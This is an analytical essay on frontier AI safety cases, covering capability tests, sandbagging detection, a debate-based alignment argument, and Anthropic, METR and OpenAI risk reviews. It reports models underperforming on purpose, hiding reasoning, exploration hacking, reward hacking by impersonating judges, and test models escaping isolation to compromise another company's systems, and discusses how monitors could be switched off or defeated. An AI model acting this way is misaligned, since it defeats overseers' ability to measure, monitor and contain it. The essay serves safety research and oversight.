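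ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two setups in its results for an earlier version of the model. In the standard setup, the model can carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The adapted setup also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that it can reuse earlier work. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the adapted one. The higher score also cost less, at $19,000 compared with $26,000, so a tester couldn't dismiss it as something only a rich attacker could afford. With reasoning effort set to none, the model still scored 96.7% in the adapted setup, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

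OpenAI had noticed the effect in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the company was puzzled by the low scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that had already solved a long-standing problem in mathematics. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official setup, where the software discarded the model's reasoning after every action. ARC Prize defended its setup by arguing that models must be tested under the same conditions to be compared fairly.

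That is a good reason to use a standard setup to rank models, but not to show that a model lacks an ability. Attackers don't have to use the standard setup, so the safety argument has to be based on the highest score any of them could get. If a change of settings can triple a score and the apprentice's score is 60%, a model would have to score below 20% in testing before the developer could conclude that attackers wouldn't get it to the apprentice's level. Puzzle games are very different from cyberattacks, so the effect on a security test might be much smaller, but a developer would have to show this by running the security test in several setups.

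OpenAI looked for the problem because it had expected its model to do well and the low score seemed wrong. On a test for dangerous capabilities, the developer hopes for a low score, so testers who get one have much less reason to search for a faulty setting. Leveson's worry about confirmation bias therefore applies strongly to such tests.

### Models that underperform on purpose

A model is sandbagging when it deliberately underperforms on a test. Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of this, and that it was less important for an argument purely about misuse. But a model that hid an ability from testers might still use it when an attacker asked for help. A model also doesn't need motives of its own to sandbag. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) points out that somebody could deliberately train it to do badly on safety tests.

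Models can underperform when told to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers measured models' normal scores on a broad knowledge test, then asked the models to aim for particular levels of accuracy. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more susceptible to these requests. This suggests the problem could grow as models improve, but a model's following an instruction to do badly is weak evidence that it would do so unprompted.

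Models can underperform even when the surrounding text only hints that a high score will lead to something bad, such as a shutdown, according to *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026). On coding tasks, however, models stated in their reasoning that they intended to do badly and then produced correct code anyway. This is somewhat reassuring for security tests, which involve a lot of code. But a capture-the-flag exercise also takes many decisions about where to look and when to give up, and a model could fail by making those badly.

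There is also some evidence that models sandbag without being told to. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) cites earlier research in which some models schemed spontaneously, including by strategically underperforming. Mowshowitz warns users to worry about sandbagging by GPT-6.2 Astra, though this is a general impression and not a test result.

Deliberate underperformance is difficult to detect. *Below-Chance Blindness* borrows a method that psychologists use to catch patients who fake memory problems. On 100 questions with four options each, somebody who knows nothing should get about 25 right by guessing. Somebody who gets only 10 right is probably recognising the correct answers and avoiding them. But when the researchers told small models to underperform, the models tended to favour answers in a particular position. A model that always picks the first option will also get about 25 right, so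 its score looks like that of a model that doesn't know the answers. The method also doesn't work for capture-the-flag exercises, because a guess almost never finds the hidden text. The chance score is therefore close to zero, and a model can't score noticeably below it.

The template relies mainly on extra training to show that a model isn't holding back. If testers train the model on examples of solved tasks, a model that was holding back should start to succeed, unless it can resist the training. Goemans and colleagues think resisting it would take a sudden jump in ability, which developers could look for by tracking how performance grows from one model to the next. They also admit that the training may fail if the examples are poor. The same training is part of the evidence that the testers tried hard enough, so one set of poor examples would weaken both that claim and the claim that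 the model isn't holding back. The panel's estimate of 19% for a model that gets around the training deserves little weight, because GPT-4o-mini's knowledge ended in October 2023, before most of this research.

A more direct way to support the premise is to test how well evaluators detect models trained to underperform. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one team trained some of five models to underperform under certain conditions and made the others into decoys. A second team had to identify which models were underperforming, and on which tests. Enough of these exercises would give a developer a measured detection rate to cite. The rate would still be uncertain, since by the usual 3/*n* rule a team that caught all of 30 planted models might miss up to 10% of similar ones. It would also be weaker evidence about models that learned to underperform in some other way.

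### How much room is left for inability arguments

An inability argument was the obvious choice when Goemans and colleagues wrote. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) used one in its sketch of a safety case for the models of the time, following the developers' safety frameworks. In early 2025, Barrett and colleagues thought such arguments might be adequate for existing models, but expected developers to need arguments about control and trustworthiness as models became more capable.

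Models seem to have reached that point for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports state-of-the-art cybersecurity performance, including a score of 100% on the security benchmark ExploitBench. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, notes that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5%. He also reports that GPT-6 Astra, given up to four attempts at each task, scored 99.2% on a test of reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Nobody could use results like these to argue that the model gives a data analyst no significant help.

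A developer could still make a narrower claim, for example that a model can't carry out the most difficult attacks by itself. GPT-6 Astra scored only 42.4% on ExploitGym, another security benchmark. But that was up from 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the ARC-AGI-3 results are a reason to ask whether a better setup would raise the score further. The narrower claim also wouldn't cover the help that the model gives to less ambitious attackers.

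Developers' safety documents now cover more than capabilities. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through OpenAI's safety report on its November models, with sections on biological, cyber and self-improvement threats, safeguards, and jailbreaks (ways of getting around safeguards). A developer arguing that a model lacks a dangerous capability doesn't need evidence about jailbreaks, because the claim is that the model would be harmless even without safeguards. Once a model is capable enough to need safeguards, the developer has to defend premises about how well they work and how the model will behave.

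## An alignment argument that lists its unproven premises

Once a model is too capable for an inability argument, its developer may have to argue that the model won't use its abilities to cause harm. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outlined such an argument in CAE. They all worked at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. They say the argument "is not strong with current techniques", and they leave some of the evidence boxes blank.

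Their hypothetical system is an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it and is slightly better than people at that research. It works for about 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends back a research paper, then the company resets the datacentre. The main danger they consider is sabotage, such as faked results in research that the company relies on.

### Training by debate

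In debate training, two copies of a model argue over a question, and a judge rewards the one that makes the better case. If true answers are easier to defend than false ones against an equally capable opponent, the model should learn to answer truthfully even when the judge couldn't have worked out the answer alone. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. A judge who can't follow the whole change can still settle the debate if it depends only on which version of a software library the company runs.

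Debate can fail if a debater splits an easy question into subclaims so hard that neither side can find the false one. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the sketch, designed prover-estimator debate to deal with it. The prover breaks a claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim on which the estimator seems to be wrong, and the debate continues on that subclaim. An estimator that suspects a hidden flaw can give low probabilities without finding the flaw.

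### Four claims and the research they await

The sketch makes four main claims:

1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game well, so that neither debater could gain much by changing strategy.
2. A model that plays well gives wrong answers at most a small fraction of the time.
3. The error rate stays low in use, because the company keeps training the model through debates about its actual work.
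4. A model with so few errors can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

These claims depend on several premises that Buhl and colleagues say they can't yet support, or can support only in part:

| Premise | What the sketch offers | Research it awaits |
|---|---|---|
| Training can find good play. | Results about a simpler kind of game | Proofs that cover realistic training methods |
| The model doesn't avoid strategies that would earn high rewards. | Early ideas, but no working method | Experiments with models that do this, and tools for examining a model's internals |
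| The debate rules defeat obfuscated arguments. | A protocol that was unpublished at the time | A proof, and tests of whether such arguments appear in practice |
| Small changes in the probabilities of subclaims don't change the answer (stability). | A blank box | Tests of how often this fails, and protocols that don't need it |
| Human judges, and the model that simulates them, make few systematic errors. | A plan for trial debates and tests of the simulator | Studies of human error, and better ways to choose and equip judges |
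| Good behaviour carries over into use. | Continued training | For riskier uses, ways to detect a model that behaves well only in training |
| A few errors are tolerable. | A plan for analysing threats and calculating the risk | Safer ways to deploy the model, and work on whether correct answers lead to safe actions |

Buhl and colleagues call a failure of the second premise "exploration hacking". For example, a debater might never point out a certain kind of flaw, so that training never reinforces pointing it out. They think exploration hacking is the main obstacle to good play but admit that this view is "mostly a hunch".

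### Exploration and stability

In their pattern for confidence arguments, Hawkins and colleagues ask how likely counter-evidence is to exist and how much of the argument would still hold if it did. The answers are very different for exploration hacking and stability.

Buhl and colleagues say very little is known about how serious exploration hacking is. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) have since concluded from experiments that it is a possible failure mode for sufficiently capable language models. A developer therefore can't assume that counter-evidence is unlikely.

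The argument would also fail if this happened. If both debaters avoid mentioning a kind of flaw, training can level off before either plays well, which makes claim 1 false. Claim 2 might still be true, but it applies only to models that play well, which this one doesn't. The developer would then have no error rate to maintain under claim 3 or use in claim 4. Further training wouldn't necessarily help, because the model could keep avoiding the same strategies.

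Claim 4 needs a reliable estimate of how often the agent takes bad actions. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and needs ten bad ones to sabotage a paper. If each action independently has a 0.1% chance of being bad, the chance of ten or more is about one in nine million. If the true rate is 1%, the chance is 54%.

Stability may well fail often, since research questions can depend on several uncertain judgments. An argument that needs ten independent subclaims to be true is about 60% likely to hold if each is 95% likely, but only 48% likely if each is 93% likely. That two-point difference changes the answer from "probably true" to "probably false", and most people couldn't justify their estimates anywhere near that precisely.

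But this failure would only slightly weaken the case for safety. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that an honest estimator can still defeat an incorrect argument when stability fails. The protocol also rejects some correct arguments, so the company gets fewer useful answers. A developer could reasonably accept this loss on safety grounds, as long as nobody later swaps the protocol for a less cautious one to get more answers. Exploration hacking passes neither test, so it deserves far more of the research effort.

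### Evidence since the sketch

The proof about obfuscated arguments now exists, but in a version dated July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that an earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem, caused by the way they had defined stability. Three of them found and fixed it. If a developer had put the earlier proof in the evidence box, the box would have looked full even though the theorem was wrong as stated. Even the corrected theorem only shows which strategies can win, and training still has to find them.

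Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, were the first to train models on prover-estimator debate from start to finish, using reading-comprehension questions. Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Guan and Hou don't consider this a refutation of the protocol, but they call the failures structural rather than a result of using small models. That seems too strong, because their models had between one and eight billion parameters and the prover often wrote subclaims that had little to do with the question.

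Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, had better results with a simpler form of debate, in which one player solves a maths problem and the other criticises the solution. The judge was a weaker model. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and it held up as training continued. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3%.

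Play also roughly settled after about 40% of training, which is some support for claim 1, but it may not have settled on the best play. When Kenton and colleagues trained the critic separately, using the correct answers, it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately, which suggests that debate had left some of the critic's ability unused. They also tested only problems with answers that a computer can check, whereas the sketch is about research that nobody can easily check.

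Their critic needed a word limit because, without one, it won almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach the players to fool the judge unless something restricts them. In *Research Update: RL on Debate Games*, Wells and colleagues (2026) saw a critic learn to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, which led the judge to reject more and more correct ones. In longer debates, the critic first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in the final round. The solutions still became more accurate. An estimator that can only state probabilities couldn't use these tactics, which favours the sketch's protocol, but the prover still argues in words.

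In experiments by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, 2026), debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), adding a critic generally made the chosen solutions more accurate. Choosing the most effective of several critiques brought no significant further gain, but the main experiments covered only 28 questions and could have missed a small effect. It is therefore unclear whether the critic has to play well, as the sketch assumes, or only has to be present.

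The evidence on judges is mixed too. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It did not improve when people heard from a single adviser, who might be arguing for either statement. Debate helped people overcome mistaken beliefs, but they were still wrong about 42% of the time. The judges in the sketch would have an easier task if the debaters could reduce each question to something simple.

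Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance. The sketch relies on a model to stand in for human judges. The models in this experiment weren't trained to imitate people, so it doesn't test that premise directly. But the results are a reason to check how a simulated judge responds to debate, as well as whether it agrees with people on ordinary questions.

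The number of errors a judge can make before training goes wrong also matters. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to "wash out" and ask only for a limit on systematic ones. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues prove in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) that the limit may have to be very low. They construct problems that debaters can learn with *d* mistakes when the judge is perfect. If the judge gives *k* wrong verdicts, the debaters' mistakes can grow in proportion to *d* × *k*. With *d* = 50, ten wrong verdicts could lead to 500 mistakes, give or take a constant factor. This is a worst case, and real research questions may be less sensitive to the judge's errors. But a developer who measured a judge's error rate at 1% couldn't conclude that the trained model's would be close to 1%.

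### A research plan that looks like a safety case

Buhl and colleagues state these premises openly. A reader can find the weakest parts of the argument in a few minutes, which was impossible with the Nimrod's safety case. But disclosing a premise does not add evidence for it. If exploration hacking happens, the agent is just as dangerous however prominently the premise was stated.

Authors can also declare only the premises they notice. The sketch's final calculation is meant to show that a low error rate prevents the agent from taking enough bad actions in a single run, but an average doesn't guarantee this. Over 100 runs of 1,000 actions each, a 0.1% error rate allows 100 bad actions, which is enough to sabotage ten papers if they are grouped ten to a run. Grouping them this way would help a model sabotage research. Buhl and colleagues discuss errors that build up across runs, and resetting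 the datacentre is partly a response to that, but it doesn't stop errors from clustering within one run.

Buhl and colleagues defend publishing an incomplete argument on the grounds that it shows researchers what to work on. In its forum version of the sketch, UK AISI says that the gaps form the basis of one of its research agendas. Pfau (2025), in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, describes how a safety case divides a broad problem into smaller ones that different people can work on at the same time. Publishing the sketch seems to have had some effect, since Guan and Hou cite its proposal to train a language model by debate and point out that Buhl and colleagues hadn't tried it.

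UK AISI also expects a guarantee from training to be only one part of an alignment safety case, alongside tests of the model's behaviour and studies of its internals. Buhl and colleagues think several independent arguments could make a decent case even if each has flaws. But the arguments may share a weakness, because a model that holds back in training might also hold back in behavioural tests.

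The opposite worry is that people will treat the sketch as assurance. Feakins and colleagues warn that safety cases for frontier AI could become "paper safety", documents that rubber-stamp a decision. They object to arguments that a model is safe to release because testers found nothing wrong with it, and contrast this with aircraft, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development. The debate sketch does better on this point because it mostly covers how the developer trains the model.

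Its detailed diagram could still mislead. A developer under pressure to release a model could copy the structure and cite Kenton and colleagues' results in the box for claim 2. The experiment is real and its result was positive, but a reviewer would have to read the paper to learn that the experiment used a different form of debate, on maths problems, with a word limit to keep the critic from fooling the judge.

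## Developers' own safety arguments and what outside reviewers found

The debate sketch describes a hypothetical system, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published safety arguments about models that people use, and outsiders have reviewed several of them. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025), concluded that there was a very low but "not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

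The pilot was practice for reports that Anthropic expected to need later. Anthropic (2025) wrote that the pilot was "not currently load-bearing" under the company's safety policy, because the model, Claude Opus 4, fell short of the relevant capability threshold. No decision to release a model depended on the result, which probably made it easier to be candid.

An internal team and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, both reviewed the pilot. METR graded each part of the argument separately in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so readers can see which premises it doubted.

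### The argument in the pilot report

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Sabotage by the model could set up a catastrophe through nine pathways. They include undermining safety research, hiding backdoors in code, corrupting the training data of later models, escaping the company's control and distorting decisions in governments.
2. Three facts about Opus 4 make all of these unlikely. It is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of independent work. On complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks. It is also unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next.
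3. Each pathway has further mitigating factors, such as the complexity of the actions that the sabotage would require.
4. The risk from each pathway is low, so the overall risk is low.

The last step holds only if the list of pathways is complete and the nine small risks add up to a small total risk. The insulin pump argument depended on the same two conditions for its list of hazards. METR rated the last step "Sufficient", its best grade, and none of METR's published objections concerns a missing pathway.

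The three claims about Opus 4 also depend on one another. Much of the evidence that the model lacks dangerous goals comes from tests of its behaviour, and a model that could hide its reasoning might mislead the testers. If Opus 4 can hide its reasoning, the claim about its goals loses much of its support.

### What METR disputed

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but its final review lists nine minor issues and three significant ones, each of which created real uncertainty about a claim without threatening the conclusion. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, many of which Anthropic addressed by revising its report. The table covers the ten remaining objections to particular premises.

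| What Anthropic relied on | METR's objection | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| A model with deceptive motives would show some sign of them. | It could act on them without writing anything down, especially if training had discouraged it from doing so. | Significant |
| The model did not distort the alignment tests by recognising them as tests. | It might have learned to recognise tests without any visible reasoning. | Significant |
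| Sabotage through certain pathways would take complex actions. | Anthropic didn't explain how it judged this, and the answer depends on its own precautions. | Significant |
| People can easily trick the model, so it can't carry out complex plans. | The two are largely unrelated. | Minor |
| The model often fails at tasks longer than tens of minutes. | With very expensive supporting software, it might reliably do hour-long programming tasks. | Minor |
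| Training for reliability would have made it hard to underperform on purpose. | Anthropic didn't describe the training, which may have used only short tasks. | Minor |
| A misaligned model would gain little by hiding its abilities. | It could mislead researchers about trends and wait for a better opportunity. | Minor |
| Auditors found the faults in models that researchers had trained to have them. | Those faults were common and easy to trigger, unlike the ones that matter most. | Minor |
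| The model's mentions of cheating fell only as fast as its cheating, so it wasn't learning to hide it. | It isn't clear how fast they would fall if it were. | Minor |
| Sabotaging research mainly means spoiling experiments or code. | A model could also steer researchers towards the wrong questions. | Minor |

The objection about complexity shows how a description can hide a premise. An action that sounds complex may be easy if nobody is guarding against it. METR thought existing models could conceivably carry out some kinds of sabotage if a company took no precautions at all. The safety argument therefore relied on Anthropic's precautions even where it seemed to be about the model's limits.

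The other two minor objections concern how Anthropic wrote the argument. METR wanted Anthropic to specify which tasks count as "complex", perhaps by how long they take, and to identify the critical evidence, meaning evidence whose failure would change the conclusion. The second request is close to asking for a list of the most important premises, which readers otherwise have to work out from a long report.

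Anthropic did not change METR's review and agreed to link to it. The objections in the table concern the last version of the argument METR saw, two days before publication, so Anthropic published it without resolving them.

### An answer that changed

METR also listed ten assumptions it expected its assessment to depend on, and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one with a brief explanation. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous capability. Others were that nobody had seen the model underperform on purpose, and that METR's access was good enough to draw out roughly the best performance Anthropic had observed.

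Several parts of the checklist concerned the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Developers read this text, often with the help of other models, for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing such intentions down, it may learn to leave them out while still acting on them. The text would then look innocent whether or not the model had bad intentions.

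Anthropic first answered that such training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later described publicly how it had handled the problem in several models.

This is the clearest case in the published reviews of an outsider exposing a doubtful premise. METR wrote the premise down as a question, so somebody at Anthropic had to look for the evidence. METR needed no special tool and did not know the answer in advance. As far as its account shows, Anthropic's first answer was an honest mistake, which suggests that a company can be wrong about its own training even when it is cooperating.

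METR could not check everything this way, and a company that wanted to mislead it could probably have done so. Anthropic relied partly on redacted details about how Opus 4.1, a later model, differed from the earlier one to argue that the report applied to both. METR saw those details and agreed, but the public can't judge them. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing effort had gone into successive models. It tried to verify the checklist answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but had interviewed only one by the time it finished the review. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies.

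### The 2026 reports

In March 2026, METR (2026) published reviews of two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. For the second review, METR had five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions.

In May, METR (2026) was much more critical of another Anthropic report, from February. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion.

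Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how people used the model. METR thought the survey showed little because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Earlier METR research had also found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. In addition, Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". Suppose 20 people received the survey, 19 said no and one didn't answer. Under the usual 3/*n* rule, counting the missing answer as a "no" lowers the upper limit on the share who would say yes only from about 16% to 15%. The small sample matters much more, unless the person who didn't answer would have said yes.

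METR also found a gap in the reasoning. Anthropic had considered the danger of AI fully automating research, but AI could contribute to the same catastrophe by greatly accelerating research before that point. An argument that full automation is far off doesn't address that possibility.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but by then it had its own test results, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated an important field of research. With only the evidence in the report, METR would probably have disagreed. A poor argument can therefore reach a correct conclusion, and the same reasoning might have led to a wrong one for a more capable model.

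METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and wrote an updated review to match. It published both but recommended the original review, which is the right choice for judging how sound the company's first argument was.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, describes the changes in Anthropic's next report. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" and revised an earlier rating of chemical and biological risk. It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests. For those months, any argument that relied on full classifier coverage had a false premise. METR's review in May could not have caught the gap because the review covered only automated research.

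The August report also contained a premise that METR could partly test. Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's data. It found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). If that means 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one.

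That is just under double, but METR's estimate of the total acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. The estimate also measured progress in models as of October, not the speed of research in July. These figures don't prove Anthropic wrong, but they make its premise look much less secure. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

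### What OpenAI requires of a safety case

OpenAI has gone further than Anthropic in adopting the term "safety case". *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports the definitions OpenAI published in September 2026. Under these definitions, a safety claim is a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test, and its assumptions and limits should be explicit. A safety case combines such claims into a structured argument that the company is adequately managing an activity's risks. The assumptions, uncertainties and remaining risk must be explicit in the safety case.

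These definitions require authors to disclose assumptions but not to support them. An OpenAI team could write "The monitoring system records everything the agent does", label it an assumption and satisfy the definition. GSN's rule is similar, but Assurance 2.0 is stricter and requires at least a justification.

OpenAI wants outside assessors to challenge its assumptions and to check whether the team followed the conditions of the safety case. The second check is especially useful because a safety case can state a condition without showing that it is met. For example, if the argument covers a model only while it has no internet access, an assessor can inspect the network to find out whether that condition holds.

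Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended the idea to training. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because models develop new behaviour as they become more capable.

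OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release, and requires a review before a model moves to the next stage. Containment matters most during research, while alignment tests and close monitoring matter most during use by staff. For such decisions, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has an internal group of company leaders recommend safeguards, senior management approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversee the decisions. Outside assessors can criticise the argument but have no vote under the framework.

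### Other companies and the law

Google DeepMind's framework also includes safety cases. Under the 2025 version, a corporate governance body must find the safety case adequate before the company makes a model with certain dangerous capabilities generally available. This body has the authority to reject a weak assumption, but it is again internal to the company.

The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to a rule about assumptions. Developers who sign it agree to explain why a model's risks are acceptable and to describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For the pilot report, one such condition would be that the model had learned to keep its plans out of its written reasoning. The duty is limited to foreseeable conditions because developers can't list ones that nobody has thought of.

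California's frontier AI act calls for large developers to summarize their risk assessments and describe how far outside evaluators took part. It is less specific about the premises of the argument. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both sets of rules. It applies to models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to internal use where a model might get around oversight.

### Whether containment and monitoring work as described

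Many of these arguments rely on containing and monitoring the model, so they assume that both work as the company describes. An incident at OpenAI shows why that assumption needs support.

OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* discusses internal security tests in which the company's models got past controls meant to isolate them and compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face. The models had reduced safeguards for the tests, so the incident provides little evidence about how often released models would behave this way. It shows that the isolation OpenAI relied on during the tests was weaker than the company had assumed.

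Monitoring can also be weaker than its test results suggest if agents can interfere with it. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of serious misbehaviour in tests, but agents leave it switched off for 2% of their working time. If misbehaviour is spread evenly over that time, the monitor still catches about 97% of it. If half of all misbehaviour happens while the monitor is off, it catches just under 50%. The test result is correct in both cases, but the safety argument needs a separate premise that agents can't interfere with the monitor, and a separate way to check that it is running.

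Anthropic let a METR researcher test this premise from inside the company. METR (2026) reports that the researcher, acting as a misbehaving model, could defeat the monitors with modest effort, but that current models would find this very hard because the monitors would also see their planning. The conclusion about current models depends on them writing their plans down, a premise METR had questioned in the pilot report. Training that discouraged models from writing down bad intentions would weaken both arguments.

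### Safety engineers' criticism

Feakins and colleagues, at the University of York, think AI developers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the engineering behind it. Researchers often justify safety cases for AI by pointing to their use in aviation and nuclear power, but Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification holds only if AI developers also adopt those industries' methods, such as identifying hazards early and managing them until the system goes out of service.

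One of their complaints is that the cyberattack template by Goemans and colleagues places evidence directly beneath the claim that the model poses no risk of novel attacks, with no argument to connect them. Most of the evidence concerns a promise to watch for attacks and respond. It supports the claim only if the developer would respond before serious harm occurred, and without a written argument this premise has no obvious place in the diagram.

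Feakins and colleagues also object to a suggestion by Hilton and colleagues that arguments about an organisation's culture matter mainly for less capable systems. They think the need for such arguments may grow with capability, since people understand the most capable models poorly and have to rely more on careful organisations. The Nimrod accident supports this view, because reviewers approved the safety work before it even though they had documents that marked work on the main hazard as unfinished.

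Some AI safety researchers dislike safety cases for a different reason. Ryan Greenblatt has argued that they have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. His argument resembles Leveson's objection to arguing for safety. Feakins and colleagues answer that making a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risks throughout development. This describes good practice, but Greenblatt could reply that a company under pressure may not follow it.

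No developer has published a direct reply to the York paper, but OpenAI's later proposals partly meet its criticism. Requiring documentation before training continues, as OpenAI proposes, would bring safety arguments into development, where Feakins and colleagues want them. But they also warn against writing separate cases for separate stages, because decisions at one stage affect the others. For example, an OpenAI team preparing a release might assume that the training team had avoided rewarding deception, while the training team assumed that later tests would detect any deception. Reviews at each stage would reveal this gap only if somebody compared the assumptions across stages.

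OpenAI's remark about emergent behaviour is also a partial defence. An aircraft engineer can usually explain what each part of an aircraft does, but nobody can yet do this for a large AI model. This is a fair reason to expect less rigorous arguments from AI developers, though it gives regulators no reason to accept the same level of risk on weaker evidence.

### Can a reviewer test premises that the company controls?

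A reviewer can find some weak premises from the public text alone. METR could see without inside information that how easily a model is tricked reveals little about its ability to carry out complex plans. But it needed answers from Anthropic to check how the company had trained the model. A reviewer usually has to talk to staff who know how things work in practice to find a premise that nobody at the company has thought to mention.

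This last kind of access has caused a dispute at OpenAI. In September 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names the first four evaluators: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many researchers think the programme falls well short of the promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them without prior approval.

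OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors and that they can ask to speak to other employees. The head of this work at OpenAI said assessors already have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. This arrangement may be enough to test a claim about a particular safeguard, but it is much less suitable for finding unstated premises, because a company can only pre-approve people it already thinks are relevant. The flight engineers who knew that the Nimrod's hot-air duct stayed on throughout the flight would probably not have been pre-approved.

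Outside reviewers sometimes see evidence that the public can't. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material, so readers know where they are relying on METR's judgment but can't check it. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to METR's conclusions except where the report notes it.

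A reviewer who depends on a company for access also has a reason not to offend it. METR publicly found Anthropic's February report inadequate, and Anthropic continued to work with it, which is evidence that reviewers don't always give in to this pressure. METR's reviews compare well with QinetiQ's conduct on the Nimrod. But METR now assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI, so if it tends to overlook a certain kind of premise, both companies' arguments could pass with the same flaw.

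Letting someone other than the company's managers choose the reviewer could reduce this dependence. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, had the authority to request an outside review of the August report. It had not done so when Mowshowitz (2026) discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report* and urged the Trust to request a review next time. OpenAI has backed two California bills, one on the infrastructure for independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors. Standards could exclude reviewers with conflicts of interest, but auditors will still need the right to question staff whom the company didn't select.
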